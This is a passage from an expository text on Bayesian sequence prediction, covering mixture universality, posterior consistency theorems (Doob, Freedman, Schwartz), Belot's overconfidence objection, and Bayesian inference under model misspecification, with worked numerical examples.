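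The same reasoning applies to any family with a computable mixture, including Markov chains of any fixed memory. Hutter claims that the universal mixture does better than classical continuous mixtures even in uncomputable environments. Dominance supports at least the weaker claim that it never does much worse, so an agent with Solomonoff's prior doesn't need a separate continuous prior over biases. In a smaller class, a designer can give the fair coin half the prior, as in the raven example. The total excess log loss is then at most ln 2 if the coin is fair, and at most ln 2 more than under Laplace's rule if it is not.

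All this requires the uncomputable part of the law to be a fixed parameter. Suppose instead that the bias on each flip is 0.2 or 0.8, according to an infinite list generated by fair coin tosses. Each flip then has its own unknown parameter, and earlier flips carry no information about it. A predictor that always forecasts 0.5 loses 0.19 nats per flip, and any given predictor loses at least that much per flip in the long run on almost every such list.

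Countable mixtures nevertheless cover much larger classes than the coins. A *stationary* law gives any pattern of symbols the same probability at every position in the sequence. Boris Ryabko built a predictor in 1988 whose average loss goes to zero on every stationary law. Daniil Ryabko obtains the same result from a mixture over Markov chains of every memory length with rational parameters. His proof uses the average uncertainty about the next symbol given the previous k symbols. For a stationary law, this uncertainty falls towards a limit as k grows, so for large enough k, older symbols add almost no information. Some Markov chain with memory k and rational parameters then predicts nearly as well as the true law, and the mixture gives that chain positive weight. But the k needed can be arbitrarily large, and no single rate of convergence holds for all stationary laws.

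On these classes any positive weights work, because some hypothesis on the list stays close to the truth forever. The weights can matter when no hypothesis does. In Ryabko's example, hypothesis k predicts k zeros followed by ones forever, and the true sequence contains only zeros. Every hypothesis eventually makes a wrong prediction, and after n zeros only those with k ≥ n are still consistent with the data. If the weights are proportional to 1/k², the total weight of those hypotheses is about 0.6/n, so the loss after 1,000 steps is about 10.7 bits. If the weights are 2⁻ᵏ, the loss is 999 bits, about the same as for random guessing. Learning in total variation doesn't depend on the weights in this way, because changing them to other positive weights doesn't change which events have probability zero under the mixture.

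### A mixture for every class

These examples raise the question of whether a Bayesian mixture is always good enough. An uncountable class might have an excellent predictor that no prior over the class can match. Ryabko (2016), in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, ruled this out for the long-run average loss, and his later book adds a bound for finite times. Take any class C and any predictor ρ. Some countable mixture ν of members of C satisfies

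Lₙ(μ, ν) ≤ Lₙ(μ, ρ) + 8 log₂ n + lower-order terms, for every μ in C and every n,

with losses in bits. The class needs no parameters, no distance and no measurability condition, and ρ need not have any connection with it. The extra 8 log₂ n comes to about 160 bits after a million observations. This is far more than Laplace's rule loses on a coin, but it is still negligible per observation.

To see why the theorem holds, we fix a length n and assign each member μ the set of strings x for which the ratio μ(x)/ρ(x) is about R. As in Ryabko's construction for total variation, we keep choosing the member whose set adds the most new probability under ρ. The added amounts never increase and their sum is at most 1, so the amount added at choice l is at most 1/l. After l choices, the uncovered part of any member's set has probability at most 1/l under ρ, and at most about R/l under that member. Somewhat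 more than R choices therefore cover nearly all of every member's set, however large the class is.

A member on that list can have a weight of roughly 1/R, and it gives the strings in its set about R times their probability under ρ. These factors cancel, so the mixture gives the strings about as much probability as ρ does. Ryabko repeats this for every range of R and every length n, which requires only countably many members in total. Rounding and weighting together lower the mixture's probabilities by a factor of about n⁸, whose logarithm is the 8 log₂ n in the bound.

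The theorem also applies when no predictor's average loss goes to zero on every sequence in the class. Let the class consist of every deterministic sequence in which the fraction of 1s tends to one third. A predictor that always assigns probability 1/3 to a 1 loses an average of about 0.92 bits per symbol on each of these sequences, and no predictor does better on all of them. By the theorem, some countable mixture of the sequences achieves the same average, although each component predicts every symbol with certainty. This is possible because, for any length n, every sequence in the class shares its first n symbols with one of finitely many sequences in the class.

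Having the true law in the class is therefore not always enough for learning. Suppose a coin's bias can change abruptly at unknown times, on up to a fraction α of the flips. A predictor has to start learning again after every change. Ryabko gives α(1 − ½ log₂ α) as the lowest average loss it can guarantee, which is 0.043 bits per flip when α = 0.01.

For log loss, nobody knows a useful condition that is both necessary and sufficient for some predictor to have a vanishing average loss on every member. One of Ryabko's sufficient conditions uses the highest probability that any member gives each string of length n. A predictor exists if the logarithm of the sum of these maxima over all strings grows more slowly than n. For two flips of a coin of any bias, the maxima are 1 for two heads, 1 for two tails and ¼ for each mixed string, so the sum is 2.5. For n flips the sum is at most n + 1, which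 meets the condition. For the class of all deterministic sequences it is 2ⁿ, and no predictor exists. The condition isn't necessary, because a mixture predicts all stationary laws even though their sum is at least 2ⁿ/n.

Ryabko also proves that the extra loss of the mixture can't always stay below a constant. His example is the class of sequences that contain only zeros from some point on, and the predictor to match is a fair coin, which loses exactly n bits on any string of length n. As n grows, any mixture over this countable class must put almost all its weight on sequences whose last 1 comes before position n. Let u be the remaining weight. The 2ⁿ⁻¹ strings of length n that end in a 1 have total probability at most u, so on at least one of them the mixture loses at least n − 1 + log₂(1/u) bits. Since u goes to zero, the excess over n bits grows without limit, though it may do so arbitrarily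 slowly. This lower bound is far below the upper bound of 8 log₂ n. The example is also only a limited objection to Bayesian prediction, because on each fixed sequence the mixture's total loss stays below a constant, while the fair coin loses a bit at every step.

The main limitation of the theorem is that it doesn't provide a way to find the mixture. The construction starts from a predictor ρ that already works and searches the entire class for the best member at every step. Anyone who could do this could use ρ instead. The theorem is still useful in proofs where the author is free to choose the prior, because the author can then assume a Bayesian predictor over C whenever C has a good predictor of any kind. It doesn't guarantee that a prior already chosen will predict well. The theorem also requires μ to belong to C, and Ryabko shows that mixtures can fail badly when μ is outside C.

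### When finitely many errors are possible

A learner whose average loss vanishes can still make infinitely many errors. For deterministic hypotheses, Lu (2023), in *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?*, determines exactly when a learner can guarantee a finite bound on its errors that may depend on the true hypothesis but not on the inputs. Each hypothesis assigns a value of 0 or 1 to every possible input. Nature fixes a true hypothesis from the class, then presents inputs one at a time, and the learner predicts each input's value before seeing it.

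The result uses the *Littlestone dimension*, which Nick Littlestone introduced in 1988. It is defined by a game in which an opponent picks each input after seeing the previous answers and tries to declare every prediction wrong. The dimension is the largest number of rounds for which the opponent can do this, whatever the learner predicts, while some hypothesis in the class still fits all the answers. When the dimension d is finite, a learner can guarantee at most d errors by keeping the hypotheses that fit the data so far, splitting them by their answer to the current input, and predicting the answer whose group has the higher dimension. Each error lowers the dimension of the remaining group by at least one.

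Lu proves that the goal is achievable exactly when the class is a countable union of classes H₁, H₂, H₃, …, each with a finite Littlestone dimension. The learner runs Littlestone's method separately on every Hₙ. At each step, it follows the method with the lowest score, where the score is n plus the number of errors method n has made so far. If the truth lies in Hₖ, which has dimension dₖ, the score of method k never exceeds dₖ + k. The learner therefore follows only the first dₖ + k methods and makes at most dₖ + k errors while following each one, so it makes at most (dₖ + k)² errors in total.

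Conversely, if a learner has a finite error limit for every hypothesis, we can group the hypotheses by their limits. The group with limit n has a Littlestone dimension of at most n, and there are only countably many groups. Lu shows the same condition applies whether the inputs are chosen by an opponent or drawn independently from an unknown distribution. His result doesn't require the learner to be computable.

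Every countable class meets the condition, since each hypothesis can form its own group. Some uncountable classes also meet it. Let the inputs be real numbers between 0 and 1, and let hypothesis h_c output 1 only at the point c. There are uncountably many such hypotheses, but a learner that predicts 1 only at points where it has already seen a 1 makes at most one error. If the hypothesis may output 1 on any finite set of points, the same strategy makes at most one error per point in the set. No single error bound covers this larger class, but it is a countable union of the classes whose hypotheses output 1 on at most n points, and each of these has dimension n.

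The number of errors here is very different from the log loss of a Bayesian with a uniform prior over c. Such a Bayesian assigns probability zero to the answer 1 at every input, so its log loss is infinite if the input c ever comes up.

Thresholds show how the condition can fail. Let hypothesis h_c now answer 1 at every input from c upwards. If c must be rational, the class is countable and finitely many errors are achievable. If c can be any real number, an opponent can keep choosing inputs inside the interval where the threshold may still lie and declare every prediction wrong. If the endpoints are handled carefully, the intervals shrink to a real number that fits all the answers. Lu notes that the class of real thresholds fails even when the inputs are independent uniform draws. A learner that always places its threshold midway between the largest input known to have answer 0 and the smallest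 known to have answer 1 errs on the t-th input with a probability of about 1/(2t). Its expected number of errors therefore grows like ½ ln n, as the log loss of Laplace's rule does.

The uncountable examples that succeed depend on inputs that can vary. In sequence prediction, the only input is the time step, and each deterministic hypothesis is a single infinite sequence. If the symbols are binary, a fixed learner's errors determine the whole sequence, because each symbol is the learner's prediction when it is right and the opposite when it is wrong. There are only countably many finite sets of times, so a learner can make finitely many errors on at most countably many sequences. Countability is therefore necessary, as well as sufficient, for some learner to make finitely many errors on every sequence in a class of deterministic binary sequences.

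Average log loss can still vanish on an uncountable class of deterministic sequences. An example from Ryabko, slightly adjusted here, is the class of binary sequences that, for every n, have fewer than √n zeros among their first n symbols. Suppose a predictor gives a zero at step t the probability 1/(t+1). Over the first n symbols, it loses at most ln(n+1) nats on each zero and at most ln(n+1) nats on all the ones together. After a million steps, its average loss is below 0.014 nats per symbol on every sequence in the class, although many of these sequences contain infinitely many zeros and the predictor gives each one a low probability.

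## Checking that a prior on a large class will learn

The bounds for next-observation forecasts require the prior to put positive weight on hypotheses that lose little per observation. Having the true law in the class doesn't guarantee this. A prior can even put weight on hypotheses arbitrarily close to the true law, in a weaker sense of "close", and still put none on those that lose little per observation.

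Statisticians study this problem as *posterior consistency*. A posterior is consistent at a law μ if, on data from μ, the posterior weight of every neighbourhood of μ goes to 1 with probability 1. Most consistency theorems assume that the observations are independent draws from one unknown distribution. Kleijn (2016) notes in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* that when the posterior is consistent in this setting, forecasts of the next observation also converge to the truth.

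### Doob's theorem

Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that the posterior is consistent at every hypothesis outside some set with prior probability zero. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives the full proof, which Doob only outlined. The theorem assumes that different parameters give different distributions, and it also requires the measurability condition that a countable class meets automatically.

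To see why, suppose nature draws the parameter from the prior. The frequencies in an infinite sample determine the distribution, and the distribution determines the parameter, so the infinite data determine whether the parameter lies in a given set B. By a theorem of Paul Lévy from 1937, the agent's probability that the parameter lies in B converges to 1 if it does and to 0 if it doesn't, except on a set of data sequences to which the agent gives probability zero. Applying this to a countable list of small sets B gives consistency.

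The proof fails if infinite data don't determine the parameter. With the coin whose first flip has an unknown bias and whose later flips are fair, the agent gets only one flip of evidence about that bias, so the posterior never concentrates. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) examines independent observations with different distributions and gives an example in which a Doob-type theorem fails.

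Even where Doob's theorem applies, it offers little reassurance, because the failures it allows are negligible only by the agent's own prior. A prior that puts all its weight on the fair coin gives the set of all other coins probability zero, so the theorem holds even though the posterior is wrong for every other coin. Miller replies that the theorem is useful when the prior is well chosen. For a family with finitely many real parameters, a prior with positive density everywhere confines the failures to a set of zero volume. But he concedes that the theorem doesn't establish whether the posterior is consistent at any given point, and that with infinitely many parameters the set of failures can be very large even for a sensible-looking prior.

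### A prior that never learns a fair coin

David Freedman showed in 1963 that a posterior can settle on a wrong distribution even when the prior gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of the true one. His data were positive integers, but in a simpler version the true distribution is a fair coin. For m = 1, 2, 3, …, hypothesis m agrees with the fair coin except that heads is certain after m tails in a row. Another hypothesis, Q, is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.25. The prior gives Q a weight of one half and divides the rest among the hypotheses m in proportion to e^(−4^m).

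For any fixed length, if m is large enough, hypothesis m gives all strings up to that length nearly the same probabilities as the fair coin does. The prior therefore puts positive weight on every neighbourhood of the fair coin, where closeness is measured by these probabilities.

Suppose the coin is fair. A run of m + 1 tails refutes hypothesis m. If the longest run in the first thousand flips is nine tails, which is about average, only the hypotheses with m ≥ 9 survive, and they started with a total weight of about e^(−262,000). Q fits the data worse than the fair coin by 0.144 nats per flip, or about 144 nats in total, so the data raise the odds of the surviving hypotheses against Q by a factor of only about e^144. In nats, this gain grows in proportion to the number of flips n, but the survivors' initial disadvantage grows roughly in proportion to n². The posterior weight of Q therefore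 goes to 1, and the forecast probability of heads converges to 0.25.

With other weights, a prior on the same hypotheses learns the fair coin. If hypothesis m has weight 1/(2m(m+1)), the hypotheses that survive the first thousand flips have a total prior weight of 1/18, and a factor of e^144 is more than enough for them to outweigh Q. The posterior then moves to ever larger m, and so towards the fair coin. Kleijn notes that Freedman's example also becomes consistent if the prior puts more weight far down the list.

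Removing Q would help too. If the class contained only capped hypotheses, some of them would always survive, so the posterior would approach the fair coin even with the rapidly shrinking weights. A designer who then adds Q to make sure the prior learns the 0.25 coin stops it from learning the fair coin. *Nonparametric Bayesian Classification* warns that putting positive weight on troublesome cases can destroy consistency elsewhere, and credits Persi Diaconis and Freedman with an example.

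Nobody would choose e^(−4^m) by accident, but Linero (2026), in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*, describes a failure he came across while reviewing someone's work. It involves the *Dirichlet process*, a common prior over the possible distributions of a measured quantity. The user supplies H, a guess at the distribution, and α, the number of observations that guess counts as. After n observations, the forecast is an average of H, with weight α/(α + n), and the observed frequencies, with the remaining weight. For any fixed α, the influence of the guess therefore fades as n grows.

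The analyst was unsure how much weight the guess deserved, so α was given a prior as well. But every distribution drawn from a Dirichlet process is discrete, so the model predicts repeated values in the data, especially when α is small. Continuous measurements never repeat, so the absence of repeats is evidence for a large α, and the estimate of α keeps rising as data arrive.

The outcome depends on how quickly the prior for α falls off. With an exponential prior of mean 1, α/n converges to about 0.466, and H keeps a 32 percent weight in the forecast however much data arrives. With a half-Cauchy prior, which falls off more slowly, the posterior converges to H regardless of the data. A half-normal prior, which falls off faster, gives the right answer. In all three cases, the resulting prior gives positive weight to every weak neighbourhood of the truth if H covers the whole range of possible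 values.

### In what sense such priors are typical

Critics objected that Freedman had needed to know the true distribution to construct his misleading prior. In 1965 he answered by showing that, among all pairs of a true distribution on the positive integers and a prior over such distributions, the consistent pairs form a *meagre* set. A meagre set is a countable union of nowhere dense sets, and a set is nowhere dense if every open region contains a smaller open region with no points in the set. According to Kleijn, the posterior's expected weight on any open region, however far from the truth, returns close to 1 again and again for a typical pair.

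The coin example shows how a small change to a good prior can ruin it. The weights 1/(2m(m+1)) work. Making them shrink like e^(−4^m) beyond m = 1,000 moves less than a thousandth of the prior's mass, but once a run of 1,001 tails has refuted the first thousand hypotheses, Q dominates the posterior permanently. The average wait for such a run is about 2¹⁰⁰² flips. Freedman's sense of "typical" doesn't depend on how long a failure takes to appear, so his theorem gives good reason not to infer consistency from the support of the prior, but little reason to expect trouble within any realistic amount of data.

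Diaconis and Freedman asked in 1986 for which parameters Bayes' rule is consistent. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) answer using computability theory in *Schnorr Randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency*. They consider computable priors in settings where the data reveal the parameter much as long-run frequencies reveal a coin's bias. Roughly, a parameter is Schnorr random if it avoids every set of prior probability zero that a program can enclose in sets whose probabilities are computable and shrink to zero. The posterior is consistent at every Schnorr random parameter, for all neighbourhoods that a program can describe and whose prior probability it can compute.

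This result is of limited use to anyone who assumes that the truth is computable. Under a continuous prior, a computable parameter is never Schnorr random, because a program can enclose it in ever smaller intervals. The theorem therefore does not cover a coin with bias 0.6 under the uniform prior, although the posterior is consistent there. Huttegger and colleagues also show that near any prior and any distribution on the natural numbers, there are a computable prior and a computable distribution for which consistency fails.

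### Schwartz's two conditions

In 1965, Lorraine Schwartz published a theorem that can establish consistency at a particular distribution. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) names this as its advantage over Doob's. Suppose the observations are independent draws from P₀, and let U be a neighbourhood of P₀. The theorem has two conditions:

- **Kullback-Leibler condition:** for every δ > 0, the prior gives positive weight to the distributions P whose divergence KL(P₀, P) is below δ.
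- **Testing condition:** some sequence of tests, each using the first n observations, separates P₀ from all distributions outside U. The probability of wrongly rejecting P₀ goes to zero, and so does the highest probability of wrongly accepting it under any distribution outside U.

If both hold, the posterior weight of U goes to 1 with probability 1.

The posterior weight outside U is a fraction whose denominator is the average of P(x₁…xₙ)/P₀(x₁…xₙ) over the whole prior, and whose numerator is the part of that average from outside U. The Kullback-Leibler condition keeps the denominator from shrinking exponentially, because the prior gives positive weight to hypotheses for which this ratio falls very little per observation. The testing condition makes the numerator shrink exponentially, because repeating a test on separate blocks of data reduces its error probability exponentially. The fraction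 therefore goes to zero.

A uniform prior over coin biases meets the Kullback-Leibler condition at the 0.6 coin. For δ = 0.01, all biases between 0.53 and 0.66 are close enough, and their combined prior weight is 0.13. A smaller δ requires a narrower interval, but the interval never shrinks to a point, because the divergence varies continuously with the bias and is zero at 0.6. The same argument works for any bias and any prior with a positive density.

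The testing condition is also easy to check here. To separate the 0.6 coin from all coins whose bias differs from 0.6 by at least 0.1, we can reject 0.6 whenever the observed fraction of heads differs from 0.6 by more than 0.05. By Hoeffding's inequality, each type of error has probability at most 2e^(−n/200), which is below one in ten thousand after 2,000 flips.

The prior that never learns the fair coin violates the Kullback-Leibler condition. Each capped hypothesis has infinite divergence because it gives probability zero to a run of tails that a fair coin can produce, and Q has a divergence of 0.144 nats per flip. The order of the arguments matters, because in the reverse order the divergences of the capped hypotheses go to zero as m grows. Linero's prior also violates the condition, because discrete distributions give probability zero to the exact values that a continuous distribution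 produces.

An example by Andrew Barron shows what the testing condition prevents. Bariletto and Walker (2025), in *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency*, describe it as the only known case in which the Kullback-Leibler condition holds but the posterior does not concentrate on densities close to the true one. The true density is uniform between 0 and 1. The prior puts half its probability on a smooth family of densities that meets the Kullback-Leibler condition, and the other half on "combs". For each N, we divide the interval into 2N² equal pieces, and a comb has density 2 on half of them and 0 on the others.

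After n observations, a comb that has density 2 at every data point fits the data 2ⁿ times as well as the uniform density. When N is large, about one comb in 2ⁿ fits this well, so the two factors cancel. Barron gives the combs at level N a total weight proportional to 1/N², so the combs that fit contribute at least a constant divided by n to the posterior's denominator. His prior puts so little weight on smooth densities near the uniform density that the smooth family's contribution falls below a constant times e^(−2√n) infinitely often. At those times nearly all the posterior weight is on combs, each of which is at total variation distance one half from the truth. No test can rule out all combs at once, because some sufficiently fine comb always has density 2 at every data point.

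The agent still forecasts well. The neighbourhood bound on log loss needs only the Kullback-Leibler condition, so the average loss goes to zero. The surviving combs match at the data points but differ on the rest of the interval, and their average is nearly uniform. A guarantee about average prediction therefore doesn't require the testing condition, but identifying the true density from the posterior does.

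Bariletto and Walker argue that this kind of failure shouldn't worry practitioners. Barron's prior is consistent at every density in its class except the uniform one, which the combs resemble. They show that, for a broader group of models, such a failure requires the prior to match the true distribution more precisely than anyone could manage without already knowing that distribution. This is a convincing reason to worry less about the testing condition, but not about the Kullback-Leibler condition, which Linero's analyst violated by accident.

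Tests always exist if "close" is defined by convergence in distribution, as *Continuous logistic Gaussian random measure fields for spatial distributional modelling* (2021) points out. For independent observations from a finite alphabet, two distributions are close in this sense exactly when they give each symbol similar probabilities, so only the Kullback-Leibler condition needs checking. Proofs can also combine theorems, as in *Bayesian Latent Class Regression with Interpretable Binary Profiles* (2025), which uses Schwartz's theorem for two of its results and falls back on Doob's for a third.

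Schwartz's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A prior with weights 1/(2m(m+1)) on the capped hypotheses learns the fair coin even though their divergences are infinite. Kleijn gives a more natural example, in which a quantity varies over an interval of length 1 with an unknown starting point. The distributions for any two different starting points have infinite divergence, yet the posterior is consistent.

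He replaces the Kullback-Leibler condition with *remote contiguity*, a weaker, asymptotic version of absolute continuity. It requires that whenever the average of the hypotheses near the truth gives a sequence of events probabilities that shrink fast enough, the true law's probabilities for those events also go to zero. This version covers observations that depend on the past, as an agent's usually do.

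All these theorems assume that the agent fixes the prior before seeing the data. *Bayesian learning* (de Heide, 2021) studies agents that add hypotheses along the way. Such an agent may never converge, even after the true hypothesis has joined the class, because it could keep adding hypotheses that fit all the past data and then fail on the next observation, much as the combs follow the data. The proposed remedy limits the prior weights of new hypotheses and replaces each one's likelihood on the old data with the probability that the agent itself had assigned to those data.

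### Belot's charge of overconfidence

Lévy's theorem implies that a Bayesian agent is certain it will converge to the truth about any yes-or-no question concerning the infinite sequence. Gordon Belot objected in 2013 that this certainty is arrogant, because for some questions failure is the typical outcome. *Pride and Probability* (Zaffora Blando, 2024) sets out the argument and the replies to it.

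Suppose an agent is predicting whether a coin will land heads only finitely often. Its prior gives a weight of 1/2 to a fair coin, 1/3 to the all-tails sequence, and 4⁻ᵏ/3 to each sequence whose last heads is at flip k. If flip n is heads, the agent's probability for "finitely often" is then 1/(1 + 2ⁿ), whatever the earlier flips were. A long run of tails brings it back towards 1. If heads come up only at flips 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the correct answer is no, but the agent's probability never converges, because it is close to 1 just before each later heads and close to 0 just after it.

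The agent assigns probability zero to the set of all sequences on which it fails, but that set is topologically typical, meaning that its complement is meagre. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* explains typicality with a game in which two players take turns adding finite strings to a growing sequence. A set is typical exactly when the second player can force the final sequence into it. Here the second player does this by adding, at every turn, a long enough run of tails followed by a heads. Belot argues that this result matters because topological typicality doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, whereas the probability of failure is the agent's own opinion.

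Simon Huttegger replied in 2015 that topology is a theory of closeness and probability a theory of rational belief, and that no general principle requires either to conform to the other. Zaffora Blando mentions a standard fact that supports him: the sequences in which the fraction of heads tends to one half form a meagre set. Someone who used topology to predict what will happen would therefore have to expect a fair coin's frequency of heads not to converge to one half.

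Other replies change the Bayesian framework. Huttegger also proposed ignoring the difference between two events when only infinitely many observations could distinguish them. Brian Weatherson recommended imprecise probabilities, and Adam Elga, like Nielsen and Stewart, suggested giving up countable additivity. Giving it up is a serious loss for learning theory, because the Blackwell–Dubins theorem depends on it.

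Zaffora Blando keeps the standard framework and asks for which questions the two senses of "typical" agree. She assumes that the prior gives every finite string positive probability. If a fixed number of flips settles the question, as with "is there a heads among the first ten flips?", the agent converges to the truth on every sequence. If finite data can confirm a yes, as with "will heads ever come up?", or a no, convergence is typical in both senses. The same holds for any quantity that a program can, with probability one, approximate to any accuracy from the data.

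The question "Will heads come up only finitely often?" is one level more complex, since no finite amount of data can confirm either answer. She shows that for each computable prior of this kind, there is a question at this level, and at every higher one, on which success is topologically atypical. One such question is whether the sequence is Martin-Löf random for the agent's own prior. The agent is always certain that it is, but a topologically typical sequence is not random in this sense.

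Her results considerably narrow the charge, but they guarantee only modest success on the simplest questions. Even the predictor that always forecasts 0.5 for the next flip converges to the truth about the first ten flips, because their outcomes are all in its data after the tenth.

Belot later found a different difficulty for computable agents. He considers data that follow one of countably many computable sequences. If a computable learner can eventually predict every sequence in a class correctly, so can a computable Bayesian. But such Bayesians can't, in general, become highly confident in their correct predictions, and they can't always use a prior that includes everything they know about which sequences are possible.

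## When the true law is outside the class

The three-coin mixture can't learn a coin with bias 0.6, but it is still guaranteed to forecast nearly as well as the best hypothesis in its class. Its extra loss compared with a given hypothesis is its *regret* against that hypothesis.

### A bound for data from any source

If hypothesis P has prior weight w, dominance gives ξ(x) ≥ w · P(x) for every string x, whatever process produced x. Taking logarithms and averaging over data from any law ν therefore gives

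Lₙ(ν, ξ) ≤ Lₙ(ν, P) + ln(1/w).

If ν is P, the first term on the right is zero and the bound is the same as in the realizable case. Otherwise that term usually grows with n, and the mixture's loss may grow with it. On data from the 0.6 coin, the fair coin loses 0.020 nats per flip, so the three-coin mixture loses at most 20.1 + 1.1 = 21.2 nats over 1,000 flips. Its forecast for heads converges to 0.5, which leaves a permanent error of 0.1.

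Laplace's rule has a similar guarantee, even though its class is uncountable. It gives each string with k heads in n flips a probability of 1/[(n+1) · C(n, k)]. Any coin gives all C(n, k) such strings the same probability, so it can give each at most 1/C(n, k). The rule's regret against every coin is therefore at most ln(n+1) on every sequence. If heads and tails alternate, the rule's forecast converges to 0.5, and no coin predicts that sequence better in the long run than a fair one.

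Low regret is of little use when every member of the class predicts badly. Suppose the flips alternate between runs of heads and runs of tails, starting with 1 head, and each run is twice as long as the one before. The first 255 flips contain 85 heads and 170 tails, so Laplace's rule gives tails a probability of 171/257, or 0.665, but the next 256 flips are all heads. By the end of that run the rule gives heads a probability of 0.667, but the next 512 flips are all tails. The forecasts never converge, and at the end of every run they favour the wrong outcome for the next flip.

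Over the first 255 flips, Laplace's rule loses 238 bits, not much less than the 255 bits lost by always forecasting 0.5. The guarantee still holds, because even the best coin for those flips, with a bias of 1/3, loses 234 bits. A predictor with a uniform prior on the probability that a flip repeats the previous one loses only about 52 bits on the same flips. Its class doesn't contain the true sequence either, but some members of that class predict long runs well.

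### Where the posterior goes

Robert Berk showed in 1966 that when observations are independent draws from a distribution outside the class, the posterior concentrates, under certain regularity conditions, on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. By the law of large numbers, the difference between two hypotheses' average log losses converges to the difference between their divergences. If the divergences differ, the ratio of posterior weights therefore grows exponentially with the number of observations. On data from the 0.6 coin, the fair coin's log loss averages 0.084 nats per flip less than the 0.8 coin's, so after 100 flips the odds in its favour are typically about 4,700 to 1.

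If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior need not settle on either. Suppose the coin is fair and the class contains only coins with biases 0.25 and 0.75, equally weighted. The posterior odds for the 0.75 coin are 3 to the power of heads minus tails, and that exponent follows a random walk. Most of the time nearly all the weight is on one coin, and the favoured coin changes infinitely often. An even average of the two coins' forecasts would give the true probability on every flip, but Bayes' rule weights each coin by how well it alone predicts the data, so the weights don't settle at one half each. The regret bound, here ln 2, also compares the mixture only with the individual coins.

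Later theorems extend Berk's result to larger classes. Grünwald and van Ommen point out in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) that the strongest ones they know of, including a 2006 theorem by Kleijn and van der Vaart, need substantially stronger conditions than consistency theorems for a correct model. Grünwald and Langford write in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that such theorems typically assume the class is either simple, such as a family with finitely many parameters, or *convex*, meaning that it contains every finite average of its members. If the class has neither property, the posterior can keep moving between bad hypotheses forever, even if the best hypothesis has a large prior weight.

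### Classifiers with lucky records

Grünwald and Langford construct such a case with a countable class. The learner must predict a yes-or-no label from an infinite list of yes-or-no features, and classifier j predicts that the label equals feature j. To apply Bayes' rule, the learner needs probabilities, so it assumes that each classifier errs at some fixed rate, independently of the features, and puts a uniform prior on that rate.

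In one version of the problem, classifier 0 errs on 20 percent of examples. The other classifiers all get the 30 percent of examples that are easy right. On the remaining 70 percent, each is right with probability one half, independently of the others, so each errs on 35 percent of all examples.

After m examples, about 0.7m have been hard, so a given bad classifier has made no mistakes with probability 2^(−0.7m). At least one of roughly the first 2^(0.7m) bad classifiers will probably have made no mistakes. If the prior weights fall only slightly faster than 1/k, that classifier has a prior weight of about 2^(−0.7m). Classifier 0 may have a prior weight of 0.99, but because it is wrong on a fifth of the examples, it gives the labels a probability of only about 2^(−0.72m). For large m, the bad classifier therefore has far more posterior weight. It will be wrong on 35 percent of new examples,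 so it will soon make a mistake, but by then another classifier further down the list will have made none.

The difference in error rates reaches its maximum of 16.1 percentage points when the best classifier errs on 20 percent of examples. A posterior-weighted vote doesn't help if the bad classifiers do slightly worse than chance on hard examples. A prior that falls faster reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With weights proportional to 1/k², the construction still works when the best classifier's error rate is below about 16 percent.

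None of this contradicts the guarantees for a grain of truth, because the law built from classifier 0 is not the true law. It ignores the information in the other features, which all agree with the label on easy examples. Grünwald and Langford note that if this law were true, the posterior would concentrate on classifier 0.

The regret bound for log loss still holds, but it limits mistakes only loosely. Each wrong guess adds at least one bit to the learner's log loss, as it did for deterministic laws. If the best classifier errs at rate e, the regret bound keeps the learner's long-run log loss to at most H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1−e) log₂(1−e) bits per example, so H(e) is also a ceiling on the long-run fraction of mistakes. For e = 0.01 the ceiling is 8 percent. For e = 0.2 it is 72 percent, which is higher than the error rate of random guessing. When the truth is in the class, low regret means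 low log loss, so the forecasts must be close to the true probabilities, but when the truth is outside, two predictors can have equally high losses while making very different forecasts. A proof that derives good decisions from log loss therefore can't simply replace realizability with the regret bound.

As a remedy, Grünwald and Langford propose choosing the classifier with the lowest value of

observed error rate + √[(ln(1/w) + ln m) / (2m)].

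After 1,000 examples, a lucky classifier with weight 2⁻⁷⁰⁰ scores 0.50. If classifier 0 has weight one half and an observed error rate of 20 percent, it scores 0.26, so the method selects it. The method provably approaches the lowest error rate in the class for every prior that gives each classifier positive weight. To get this guarantee, the learner gives up Bayes' rule, and the guarantee covers only classification errors on independent examples.

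### Easy data that mislead a regression

Grünwald and van Ommen found similar behaviour in a much more ordinary problem, fitting a curve to points. To generate each point (X, Y), they toss a fair coin. On heads, X is uniform between −1 and 1 and Y is normally distributed noise with mean zero. On tails, the point is exactly (0, 0). The learner considers polynomials of degree 0 to 50 and assumes that the noise around the curve has the same variance everywhere. This assumption is false because about half the points have no noise.

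The best curve is the flat line Y = 0, which is in the class and has substantial prior weight. Yet with 100 points the posterior favours wiggly polynomials that predict Y badly. The learner does very well if it sees only the noisy points, so the points that lie exactly on the line cause the failure. In further experiments that replaced the powers of X with independent random inputs, the posterior moved to more and more complex models as the data grew. With a single model of high but finite dimension, the learner eventually recovered, but only after far more data than a correct model would need. These results come from simulations, and Grünwald and van Ommen leave open how often real data behave like this.

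The learner's averaged forecast still has a lower log loss than the best single hypothesis, an effect called *hypercompression*. A likely explanation is that the polynomials agree near X = 0 and disagree elsewhere, so the averaged forecast is narrow where the data have no noise and wide where they are noisy. No single hypothesis in the class can vary its spread in this way. But the averaged curve predicts Y poorly, with a high squared error.

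Their repair raises each hypothesis's likelihood to a power η, the *learning rate*, before multiplying by the prior. Ordinary Bayes uses η = 1, and with η = 0 the learner ignores the data. For the three-coin mixture after eight heads in ten flips, lowering η from 1 to 0.4 reduces the weight of the 0.8 coin from 0.87 to 0.67 and raises the weight of the fair coin from 0.13 to 0.31.

Their SafeBayes algorithm chooses η by running through the data once for each candidate value. Before each observation, it computes the expected log loss of a single hypothesis drawn at random from the current posterior, and it picks the η with the lowest total. Ordinary Bayesian methods would instead score the averaged forecast, which tends to favour an η close to 1 because that forecast's log loss is misleadingly good. With the 100 points, SafeBayes chose η ≈ 0.4 and predicted well. When the model was correct,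 it was hardly worse than ordinary Bayes. An agent may have reason to use SafeBayes if its rewards depend on something other than log loss, but not if it cares only about log loss.

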